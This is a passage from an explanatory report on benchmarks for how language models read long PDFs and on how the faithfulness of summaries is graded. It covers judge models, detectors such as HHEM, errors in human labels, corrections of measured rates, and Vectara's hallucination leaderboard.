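Models score low when they answer without the document, so memory and guessing contribute little to their results. They contribute least on table questions, where no model scored above 4.2% without the document. On LongBench v2, by contrast, GPT-4o answered a third of the questions correctly without the texts.

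Even when given only the right pages, the best model fell 18 points short of a perfect score. Those lost points must come from misreading, faulty reasoning or mistakes in the answer key, since the model didn't have to find the pages. Every model did worst on tables, where the best score was 76.0%, compared with 88.9% for complicated layouts.

The models scored by far the lowest on tables in financial reports. Given the right pages, the nine models averaged 28.9% on these tables, against 74.3% on tables in academic and scientific documents. When Sourati and colleagues added the annotators' typed copies of the tables to the same pages, GPT-5.4's score on the financial tables rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. They conclude that the answers were on the pages and the model had failed to read them. This is probably mostly right, since the model could evidently do the arithmetic once it had clean numbers.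 But a typed copy also shows the model which table to use, and it would supply the right table even if the page label pointed to the wrong page, so misreading may not account for the whole 41-point gain.

The second and third columns show that every model scored lower with retrieved pages than with the right ones, by 2 to 19 points. The gap for Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.9 points, but it is probably nearer ten on the long documents, because single-page chart documents need no search and so lower the average. When the search had found all the necessary pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost little. The Gemini 2.5 models still lost a lot, often citing the right page but giving a wrong value from it.

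The search programs did worse in the cases where people need them most. ColPali, which compares the question with images of the pages, put 85.2% of the needed pages in its top three when the evidence was on one page, and 70.0% when it was on two or more. It also found fewer of them in longer documents. A text-only search program found 63% of the needed pages overall.

Searching repeatedly can recover most of the loss that occurs when a single search chooses the pages. Using GPT-5.4, a system called SimpleDoc, which refines its search as it goes, scored 77.9%, compared with 74.4% for a single search and 78.8% when the model was given the right pages. SimpleDoc cost more to run than a single search. Another repeated-search system, which relied mainly on searching text, scored 61.4%, worse than the single search.

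### Retrieval or the whole document

The last two columns of the VELD-QA table compare giving a model three retrieved pages with giving it every page. Older and smaller models did better with the retrieved pages, including Muse Glimmer 30B, which gained 13 points. The newest models did better with every page, by 2.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and about 4 for the two Claude models.

Part of this reversal comes from the setup. The researchers used ColPali for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models, and a better search program, ColQwen2, for the others. ColQwen2 put 88.3% of the needed pages in its top three results, compared with 82.9% for ColPali, so the models that appeared not to need retrieval were also the ones tested with the weaker search program. When reading "every page", the models worked through documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their notes, which gives a weak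 model more chances to lose information.

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models retrieved passages with giving them full documents, using text alone. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. Each model answered every question three times, once with passages retrieved by meaning, once with passages retrieved by keyword, and once with the full text of all three machines' manuals. GPT-5 Pro then marked the responses against expert-approved answers.

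With the full manuals, 73.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 65.4% for search by meaning. Keyword search did worst with both models. The weaker model answered more questions correctly with all the manuals (70.4%) than the stronger model did with retrieved passages (67.3%). But reading everything cost 26 times as much per question.

These small models did better when given everything, whereas the weaker models in VELD-QA did worse. The likeliest reason for the improvement is that the manuals fitted into the models' context windows as text, so the models could read them in one go. We can learn little from this result about how models handle diagrams and warning labels, which were missing from the text. Some of the expert answers also drew on safety regulations that the researchers did not supply, which may have lowered the scores of both approaches.

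So neither approach is better in general. Paying 26 times as much to answer a question about one clause in one contract would usually be a waste.

### Pointing to the evidence

People who rely on an answer from a long PDF may want to see where it came from. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can show this. For each question, a model must return the pages it used, rectangles around the relevant parts of those pages, the facts it read there, and the answer. The benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 PDFs with an average of 51 pages. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, and 13 people wrote the answers and marked the evidence.

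The page and region scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's choices that were right with the share of the marked evidence that it found. The strict region score counts only rectangles that properly cover the evidence, while the lenient one also accepts imprecise rectangles.

| Model | Answers correct (%) | Pages | Regions, strict | Regions, lenient | Facts consistent with the evidence (%) |
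|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 58.9 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 42.9 | 63.0 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 84.0 | 44.5 | 55.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 71.9 | 59.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most correct answers but scored only 39.7 on regions. Feng and colleagues scored regions only on pages that the model had correctly identified, so failure to find pages doesn't explain the low score. They report that no model gave complete evidence for more than 29% of its correct answers, and they take this as a sign that a model can answer correctly without trustworthy reasoning.

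The region scores support that view less than they appear to. A model can read a number correctly without being able to draw an accurate rectangle around it. GPT-5.4 drew the best rectangles of any model but gave the fewest correct answers of the four in the table. Documents can also repeat the evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) estimates that for about 30% of a sample of MMLongBench-Doc questions, the needed fact also appears somewhere the benchmark's annotators had not marked. If DocScope's documents are similar, some models lost points for citing a correct copy that was not marked.

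For most readers the page number matters more than the rectangle, and 93.0% of the pages that Gemini 3.1 Pro cited were correct. But nearly a third of the facts it reported from the correct pages did not match the marked evidence, although some may have been true statements that the annotators had no reason to mark. Someone who copies a correct answer and its explanation into a report may therefore also copy errors from the explanation.

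### GDP.pdf

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released the GDP.pdf benchmark in April 2026. Its 100 tasks come from people in ten fields, including finance, law, healthcare, insurance and construction, who submitted questions from their own work along with the original PDFs. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the tasks cover 4,592 pages and have 1,275 marking criteria, an average of about 46 pages and 12.75 criteria per task.

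*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways models fail on these questions. In one task, models had to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. Most ignored a footnote that changes Mastercard's date and removes it from the list. In another, a policyholder has had a collision with a motorhome whose owner lives in it full time. Models applied the clause that grants cover but not the exclusions that take it away. When asked about drilling a particular titanium alloy, every model recommended a type of drill bit that is reasonable in general but that the supplied document advises against.

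Length did not predict difficulty well, and some of the hardest tasks are one-line questions about a single table or figure. Scores are low partly because Surge AI kept only tasks on which at least two leading models had made a serious error.

A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, without seeing the PDF. The headline score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which a response meets every criterion. This rule is harsh, as an example on Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* page shows. The question was which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders, are associated with mutations in the TNXB gene, and how to tell them apart. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the right subtype, explained its cause and inheritance, and listed its main features. It met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed the task because it also listed CAH-X, a related syndrome that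 is not a separate subtype according to the answer key. The response had introduced its list as "subtypes and clinical presentations", so a more generous marker might have let it pass.

Most failures are not such near misses, as some arithmetic shows. An early table from Surge AI gives GPT-5.5 an all-pass rate of 25%, and says that it met 76.8% of criteria on average. If each criterion were a separate gamble with a 76.8% chance of success, the chance of meeting all the criteria in a typical task would be

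0.768^12.75 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. Tasks with unusually few criteria would raise the overall figure somewhat, but a typical task would need only about five criteria for this calculation to give 25%. The errors must therefore cluster in some tasks and leave others untouched.

GPT-5.5 met all the criteria on 25% of tasks and averaged 76.8% overall, so it must have met about 69% of the criteria on the remaining tasks. With an average of 12.75 criteria per task, it missed about four on each task it failed, on average.

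One early mistake can cause several of these misses. In one construction task, a model must find the most common window type in a schedule and then count the windows of that type on a floor plan. If it reads the wrong row of the schedule, it will count the wrong windows and fail every criterion that depends on the count.

The all-pass rate can also differ widely between models with similar averages. In the same early table, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 73.0% of criteria, less than four points below GPT-5.5, but passed only 14% of tasks. The all-pass rate is more relevant to someone who has to hand in the finished work, though the average may be more informative for someone who will check and correct a draft anyway.

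The best score in Surge AI's own runs has risen ten percentage points from that 25% within a few months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.7% in July 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol now leads Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard with 35%. The leaderboard also allows comparisons between successive models of the same line.

| Model line | All-pass rate in Surge AI's runs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 5.6: 30.7; 6: 26.4; 6.1: 35.0 |
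| Claude Opus | 4.7: 21.0; 4.8: 24.0; 5: 24.0; 5.5: 30.6 |
| Claude Fable | 5: 29.8; 5.1: 27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.6: 18.0; 5.5: 31.4 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.6: 14.0; 3.7: 23.8; 3.8: 23.2 |
| Grok | 4.3: 8.0; 4.5: 14.0; 4.6: 17.2; 4.7: 22.8 |

Most model lines improved considerably over the year, but newer models did not always score higher. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2.2 points below Fable 5. Surge AI runs each task five times, so this amounts to 11 fewer passes in 500 attempts and could easily be chance. The 4.3-point drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol is harder to attribute to chance. It may partly reflect Sol's changed place in OpenAI's lineup. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship, but in the next generation GPT-6 Astra was the stronger model and scored 34.2%.

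Surge AI sends each PDF straight to the developer's service, so the scores depend partly on how that service processes the file before the model gets it. The models have no tools, and might do better if they could enlarge part of a floor plan or run a calculation.

Artificial Analysis runs the same 100 tasks, but it extracts the text itself, sends it with images of the pages, and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge instead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The company warns that its scores and Surge AI's are not directly comparable, and the effect of page preparation on Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that the warning is justified. (The research group Epoch AI also publishes a chart of GDP.pdf scores, but it reproduces Surge AI's figures and is not a third set of measurements.) The highest score in Artificial Analysis' runs is 33.4%, for Gemini 4 Neon. The two companies' results don't establish which model is best, but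 despite using different inputs and judges, both find that the best models fully complete only about a third of these tasks.

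## How a summary is judged faithful or unfaithful

To judge whether a summary is faithful, a grader has to compare it with the source document. The judge model for GDP.pdf can grade answers without the PDF because it uses a list of criteria for a good answer, but no such list could cover every unsupported statement a summary might make. The grader can be a person, an entailment checker, a trained detector or a judge model. All of them make mistakes, which affect the published hallucination rates.

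### Marking by people

Annotators can judge a whole summary, each sentence or particular words. Researchers then use different rules to convert these judgements into a single label, faithful or unfaithful. Atasoy and colleagues worked with two sets of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. In SummEval, three experts scored each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary is faithful only if all three gave it a 5. In QAGS-C, three annotators judged each sentence, and a summary is faithful if every sentence got at least two of the three votes, so one dissenting annotator is not enough to make it unfaithful.

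Marking individual words gives the most information. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark the unsupported words in each summary and sort them into three kinds. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the source or adds something that is neither in the source nor true. A "benign" one adds something a reader would accept, such as common knowledge. A "questionable" one is a case on which people may reasonably differ. In the museum summaries, "eight weeks" would be unwanted and "the capital of Portugal" would be benign.

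Even these specialists often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.749 for distinguishing consistent summaries from those with unwanted hallucinations. It fell to 0.679 when "benign" was included as a third category, and to 0.582 when "questionable" was included instead. These scores were calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues attribute this to how easily even professionals overlook an error.

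The choice of what to count can change which model looks best. If only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place among the ten models in FaithBench, with 48.0% of its summaries affected. If all three kinds count, the figure is 82.7% and it drops to seventh, because it added many benign details. (Both rates are high because Bao's team picked difficult summaries.)

### Entailment checking

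Well before they had chatbots, researchers had models that could predict whether one sentence follows from another, a task called entailment or natural language inference. Given a premise and a second sentence, the model estimates the probability that the premise entails the second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Early attempts to check summaries this way used the document as the premise and the summary as the second text, and did little better than guessing.

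In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed entailment models' poor performance at judging summaries to input length. These models are trained on pairs of single sentences and work poorly on whole documents. In one example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary was unsupported, yet a model given the whole document and summary together assigned a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary. The researchers then had the model compare every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary.

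| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The bottom row shows the highest number in each column, which is the strongest support any document sentence gives that summary sentence. The third summary sentence stands out. In the simpler version of SummaC, the summary's score is the average of the bottom row, here 0.67. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the numbers in a column, so that a single extreme value matters less.

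This method has two weaknesses. First, a summary sentence may need support from two sentences in the source. "The café will stay open while builders replace the roof" is faithful to the museum item, but no single sentence of the item entails it. Second, averaging reduces the effect of a single error on the score. A ten-sentence summary with nine well-supported sentences and one invented one will score about 0.9.

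Laban and colleagues tested SummaC on six sets of human-labelled summaries, and the version with the trained layer reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, about five points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of unfaithful summaries that the grader flags, and specificity, the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when most summaries are faithful. In one of the six sets, 90.6% are, so a grader that passed everything would score 90.6% on ordinary accuracy but 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as guessing.

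A single sentence can mix true and false statements, so later methods split summaries further, into claims. The sentence about the Harbour Museum "in the capital of Portugal" makes at least two claims, that the museum is in the capital and that it will close for eight months. A language model usually splits the summary, and then a detector or judge model checks each claim against the document.

Whether it helps to split a summary into claims before checking it depends on the grader. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared the two approaches on four sets of labelled summaries. The average balanced accuracy of AlignScore-large, a small detector, rose from 58.3% on whole summaries to 65.2% on claims. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, scoring 77.4% with the best instructions, against 73.0% on claims. A strong model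 can probably find the dubious claim without help, and splitting adds a step that can go wrong.

### Trained detectors

The best-known detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and uses HHEM to rank language models. HHEM is a classifier that takes a source text and a response and returns a number from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support), without an explanation. In its published tests, Vectara treats a score above 0.5 as faithful.

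Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example in which the source describes the plot and cast of the film *Boyhood*, and the summary adds the names of a director and two writers. The first version of HHEM clearly passed this summary with a score of 0.98, while HHEM-2.1 failed it with 0.26. Such detectors are attractive mainly because they are fast. HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds to check a text of about 4,000 tokens on a consumer graphics card, whereas a claim-by-claim check with GPT-4 could take 35 seconds.

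Different versions of HHEM can give very different results. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.3, which the company sells, with HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download. When Vectara grouped the summaries in the RAGTruth collection by source length, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the unfaithful summaries in every group, while HHEM-2.1-Open never caught more than 37.7%. On summaries of council meetings from another collection, HHEM-2.3 caught 58.6% of the unfaithful ones when the source was short and 73.2% when it was longer.

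Vectara ran these tests itself and profits if customers prefer the paid version. RAGTruth may also be an easy test for Vectara's detectors. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, report that the company trained HHEM-2.1-Open on other examples from RAGTruth, which makes the open version's poor result there more striking. A researcher who downloads the open version and reports "the HHEM score" may miss most of the errors that the paid version would find.

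### Judge models

A judge model gets the document, the summary and instructions for marking. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict, which makes mistakes easier to spot. It also costs more than a small detector, and its verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions. Bao and colleagues tried two sets of instructions with four OpenAI models. All four did worse with the set that asked for written step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 56.2% to 52.2%. Models trained to reason did better than the others with either set.

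A judge model can also change without notice. Vectara repeated a published test of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same instructions and found that the balance between missed errors and false alarms had nearly reversed. It suspected that OpenAI had updated the models. Vectara was promoting HHEM as an alternative, but the concern is reasonable. A benchmark that uses a judge model should name the exact version.

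A model used as a judge may also favour its own writing, which is one reason FACTS Grounding, a test of long answers, uses a panel of judges. Tamber's team looked for this bias and found none in the clearest case. Two other judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash as the model with the fewest hallucinated responses, but Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second when it was the judge.

### FaithBench and the summaries that detectors disagree about

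Bao and colleagues wanted to pay specialists to mark only errors that some programs would miss. They took summaries that Vectara had collected for its rankings and ran five graders on them: three trained detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. They then selected passages where the graders disagreed about at least seven of the ten models' summaries. After removing garbled passages and some about European sports, whose terms the annotators didn't know, they had 75 passages and 750 summaries.

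The best grader on this set, a claim-by-claim check with GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Most graders scored between 50% and 60%, including HHEM-2.1-Open at 52.0%. The most common mistake was passing a summary that contained an unwanted hallucination.

These scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the summaries. Suppose two graders each judge 90% of summaries correctly and their mistakes are independent. The first is right and the second wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of summaries, and the reverse happens on another 9%. If a researcher keeps only the 18% on which they disagree, each grader's accuracy on those summaries is 50%, the same as random guessing.

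The real procedure used five graders and included some summaries on which they agreed, so the effect is less extreme. Tamber and colleagues measured the same graders' scores on other collections, which make the size of the effect easier to judge. The table gives balanced accuracy, in per cent, for verdicts on whole summaries. Both judge models received the same instructions.

| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
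|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

GPT-4o scored 18 to 23 points lower on FaithBench than elsewhere. It helped select the summaries, so the effect in the coin-toss example may have lowered its score. But o3-mini was not used to select them and still lost 12 to 20 points, so most of the drop seems to come from the summaries, which are hard for any grader. Around 80% is a better guide than 62% to how well the judge models of early 2025 did on ordinary short summaries.

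The FaithBench column also differs slightly from Bao's own results because Tamber's team left out benign and questionable cases. Neither version provides much evidence about long documents, since half of the FaithBench passages have between 106 and 380 words.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve judge models by giving them human annotations of other summaries of the same article. Their method, FaithJudge, gives the judge the article and nine summaries of it by different models, along with the words that annotators marked in each summary and the labels they assigned. The judge then classifies a tenth summary as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers withheld the human labels for the tenth summary and compared them with the judge's verdicts.

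With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the 599 FaithBench summaries with a clear label rose to 84.0%, from between 63.3% and 68.8% depending on the instructions. When Tamber and colleagues included the benign and questionable cases and counted them as unfaithful, the gain was smaller, from 65.2% to 77.6%, according to their poster. On the easier RAGTruth summaries it was smaller still, from 80.3% to 84.9%. Adding votes from other models did not improve on o3-mini alone.

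In one example, Grok 3 summarised an article about an explosion at a chemical plant in China, and FaithJudge flagged two changes that a hurried reader would probably miss. The article calls the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic", but the summary dropped "reportedly". The summary also stated that an earlier explosion caused no casualties, while the article mentions only that there were no reports of any.

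The labelled examples can help a judge locate errors, because different models tend to make mistakes about the same sentence of an article. They also show how strict the annotators were. Both effects make the judge agree more with these particular annotators, and it will reproduce their mistakes as well as their standards. Tamber and colleagues themselves found some wrong labels in FaithBench.

FaithJudge only works for documents that people have already annotated. That suits a benchmark, which uses the same documents for every model, but FaithJudge can't check the summary of a new contract.

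### Errors in the human labels

All of these accuracy figures treat the human label as correct. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured how often human labels are correct. They trained 18 annotators in two rounds to check each sentence of an answer against supplied texts. After the training, a single annotator chose the right label about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. There were four labels, so some of these mistakes would not have changed the verdict of faithful or unfaithful. The researchers suspected that long texts made the task hard, and for the finished dataset they collected up to six opinions on each sentence.

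Their texts average 9,300 characters, or roughly 1,500 words, while the median text in LongBench v2 has 54,000 words. Annotators presumably miss more in book-length documents.

The programs also did worse on longer texts, with F1 0.09 to 0.23 lower for texts over 5,000 characters than for texts under 1,000. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell from 0.71 to 0.62, and a detector trained on the dataset fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Length may not explain the whole drop, because F1 also depends on how common errors are, which may differ between the short and long texts.

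In the cases described earlier, where both of Atasoy's models disagreed with the human label, annotators missed real errors more often than they marked errors that weren't there. Reviewers sided with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models flagged an error that the original annotators had not marked, but in only 27 of the 40 where both models passed a summary that the annotators had failed. The true difference could be smaller, because a model's description of a specific error may have swayed the reviewers more than its statement that nothing was wrong.

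Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suggest why people overlook errors. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators who give one label to a whole summary go by their general impression and pass it if most of it is right. To test this, they had five small open models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries. They then calculated both the minimum of each summary's sentence verdicts, which follows the strict definition, and the average. If annotators are strict, their labels should match the minimum better.

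The average matched better than the minimum for all five models in two of the collections and for three of the five in the others. Model errors could produce this result even if the annotators were strict, because one wrong verdict on a sentence can change the minimum a lot but the average only slightly. The researchers checked the models against 492 hand-labelled sentences and concluded that the models were accurate enough to rule out this explanation.

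However, one of the two clearest results is weak evidence about annotators. It comes from HaluEval, for which a language model was instructed to write the unfaithful texts. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues list HaluEval as having no human-verified labels. If they are right, its labels can't show how people judge summaries.

Zhang's team looked at summaries labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Outside HaluEval, a person confirmed the error in 37 of 51 such sentences. Depending on the collection, 2% to 40% of the "faithful" summaries contained such a sentence. Annotators who mark individual words, as in FaithBench, are less likely to miss such errors because they have to go through the summary piece by piece.

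Labels from a model are not a safe substitute for human labels. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues scored a judge model against labels that a model had produced from the same instructions, minus three examples. The judge's F1 was 0.93 against those labels but 0.69 against the human labels. Two judges that are so alike will share many mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

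### What newer judges achieve

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, October 2026) combines six human-labelled datasets, including FaithBench and RAGTruth, into 6,461 examples. Just over half are summaries, and the rest include answers, biographies and translations. A grader has to find the unsupported words, not just mark the whole text as unfaithful, and is again scored by F1.

GPT-5 mini with reasoning scored 0.691 for finding the right sentences, the best of the seven methods tested, and 0.498 for finding the exact words. A detector trained on RAGTruth scored slightly higher on exact words, at 0.518, but did much worse on unfamiliar material. It scored 0.835 on summaries from RAGTruth and 0.323 on those from FaithBench, where GPT-5 mini scored 0.387. Reasoning helped every model that Huang and Lane tested both with and without it, and raised GPT-5 mini's score for exact words from 0.425 to 0.498.

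The score for exact words understates how well the judge, GPT-5 mini, finds errors, because it often found the right error but marked its boundaries differently. Of the 10,066 passages that people had marked, it marked at least part of 7,542, or 74.9%. Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 to classify the 2,524 passages it missed, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to faulty human labels. If that is correct, and the labels on the other passages are sound, GPT-5 mini found about 89% of the real errors. But nobody checked these classifications by hand, and GPT-5.4 comes from the same developer as the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes. Most of the remaining misses were subtle, such as a claim slightly broader than the source supports.

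More than half of the summaries in SHAM-Bench come from systems that predate today's language models, and 91% of these older summaries contain errors. On them, a detector that flags nearly everything scored 0.906 for finding the sentences with errors, ahead of GPT-5 mini's 0.885. On FaithBench, which has newer summaries, GPT-5 mini scored 0.493. These scores are not an upper limit on how well models can judge summaries in late 2026, because GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025 and Huang and Lane did not test any of the current leading models as judges.

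### How a grader's errors change the reported rate

A benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the grader flags, which is not the same as the share that are unfaithful. The flagged summaries come from two groups. Some are unfaithful, and the grader catches a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. The others are faithful, and it wrongly flags a fraction of these equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two groups gives

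observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, which would be good by the standards of this section. An older model writes 1,000 summaries, 6% of them unfaithful, and a newer model writes 1,000, 2% of them unfaithful.

| True rate | Unfaithful summaries caught | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged | Observed rate |
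|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 48 of 60 | 47 of 940 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 6.5% |
| 0% | 0 of 0 | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% |

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of faithful summaries, even a perfect model will appear to hallucinate 5% of the time. These false alarms also make the newer model's improvement look smaller. It makes a third as many errors as the older model, but its summaries are flagged about two thirds as often, and three quarters of those flags are false alarms. The checker's specificity, meaning the share of faithful summaries it correctly passes, matters more as models improve, because nearly all the summaries are then faithful and false alarms outnumber real errors.

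The bias can also go the other way. With these values, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that an apparent improvement may therefore come from the judge and not the model. They recommend solving the formula for the true rate, a correction that statisticians have used since 1978:

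true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

An observed 9.5% then gives 0.045 ÷ 0.75, which is the correct 6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction. But estimating the sensitivity and specificity takes many human-labelled examples. In one of Lee's illustrations, about 200 labelled examples leave a range of plausible true values ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to tell 2% from 6%. For a poor grader, the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the correction unstable.

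The labelled examples also have to resemble the summaries in the benchmark. On FaithBench's clear cases, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones, a false-alarm rate of 13.3%. If that rate held across the whole benchmark, no model could score below 13.3%, but the poster by Tamber and colleagues lists 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. FaithJudge must therefore have a much lower false-alarm rate on the full set of texts, which includes easier ones from RAGTruth. Putting the FaithBench figures into the formula would give Gemini 2.5 Flash a negative hallucination rate.

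Comparisons between models also assume that the grader catches each model's errors equally well, which may not be true if newer models make subtler mistakes. If 6% of each model's summaries were unfaithful, but the grader in the table caught 80% of the older model's unfaithful summaries and only 50% of the newer one's, the observed rate would fall from 9.5% to 7.7% with no real improvement.

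## Hallucination rates on Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Vectara, the company behind the HHEM detector, has ranked language models by hallucination rate since 2023. Each model summarises the same collection of articles, and HHEM classifies each summary as faithful or unfaithful. Vectara has used two collections. By August 2025, 27 models had hallucination rates of 2% or less on the first. Several of the leading models had rates above 10% on the second, which Vectara introduced late that year.

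### From an article to a percentage

Vectara sends a model each article with a fixed prompt, and HHEM scores the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of the model's summaries that score below 0.5.

The current prompt is for a concise, factual summary of no more than 20% of the article's length. It also includes the instruction "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge", which is stricter than the usual idea of faithfulness. For example, the museum in the first section's news item will close for eight months from 3 March. Most readers would accept a summary stating that it will reopen in November as faithful, but the prompt forbids that inference. A rate measured with this prompt therefore depends partly on how literally a model follows instructions.

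If an article is unreadable or has too little content, the model is supposed to reply with a set sentence saying it can't summarise the text. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports an answer rate beside it, because a model could otherwise improve its ranking by refusing difficult articles. Its first charts for the second collection included only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles. Even with this cutoff, a model that refused 5% of the articles and hallucinated in 10% of its summaries of the rest could have had a rate as high as 14.5% if it had attempted them all.

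The first collection had a better safeguard against models gaining by refusing to summarise documents. According to Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of Vectara's page from 12 August 2025, Vectara calculated the rates from the 831 documents, out of 1,000, that every model had summarised, so a document that one model refused didn't count for any of them.

### How the first collection became too easy

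According to Tamber and colleagues, the articles in the first collection came from sources such as CNN, the *Daily Mail*, the BBC and Wikipedia, and had a median length of 217 words. A quarter had 42 words or fewer, close to the museum item's 34.

The table shows August 2025 results for several lines of models, from older to newer. The figures are comparable because Vectara scored all the models with the same generation of HHEM.

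| Line of models | Hallucination rate on the first collection (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 1.9; GPT-4: 1.8; GPT-4o: 1.5; GPT-4.1: 2.0; GPT-5 at high reasoning effort: 1.4 |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | o1: 2.4; o3: 6.8 |
| Google Gemini Pro | original: 7.7; 1.5: 9.1; 2.0: 0.8; 2.5 (March 2025): 1.1; 2.5 (June 2025): 2.6 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet | 3: 16.3; 3.5: 4.6; 3.7: 4.4; 4: 4.5 |
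| Anthropic Claude Opus | 3: 10.1; 4: 4.8; 4.1: 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V | 2.5: 2.4; 3: 3.9; 3 (March 2025): 8.0; 3.1: 5.5 |

Google's and Anthropic's models from late 2024 and early 2025 had much lower hallucination rates than their early models. Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, both from 2023, had rates of 17.4% and 14.1%. Anthropic's rates then stayed between 4.2% and 4.9% over several releases, even though those models were much better at other tasks. DeepSeek's rate more than tripled between V2.5 and the March 2025 version of V3. OpenAI's general models had little room to improve, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was already at 1.9%.

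Model size was also a poor predictor of hallucination rate. Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a phone, had a rate of 3.7%, slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.1's. GLM-4-9B, a small open model from Zhipu AI, had a rate of 1.3%, lower than GPT-4o's. Within a family, larger models sometimes did better. Llama 2's rate fell from 11.3% for the smallest version to 5.9% for the largest, but Qwen3's rates showed no consistent trend with size.

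The differences at the top of the ranking were too small to mean much. Finix-S1-32B, from the Chinese company Ant Group, led with 0.6%, while GPT-4 had 1.8%, a gap of about ten summaries. Even if the detector made no mistakes, a measured rate of 1% on 831 documents is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2%. Vectara said it replaced the collection partly because models were clustered at the top.

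The leaderboard's ranking may also have been wrong. Tamber and colleagues compared its ranking of ten models with the ranking by human annotators in FaithBench, counting all three kinds of hallucination. The two rankings ordered 16 of the 45 possible pairs differently. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 22, so the leaderboard was only moderately informative about these ten models. Some of the difference must come from the documents, because FaithBench uses only 75 of the collection's passages, chosen because they were hard to grade.

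### The second collection

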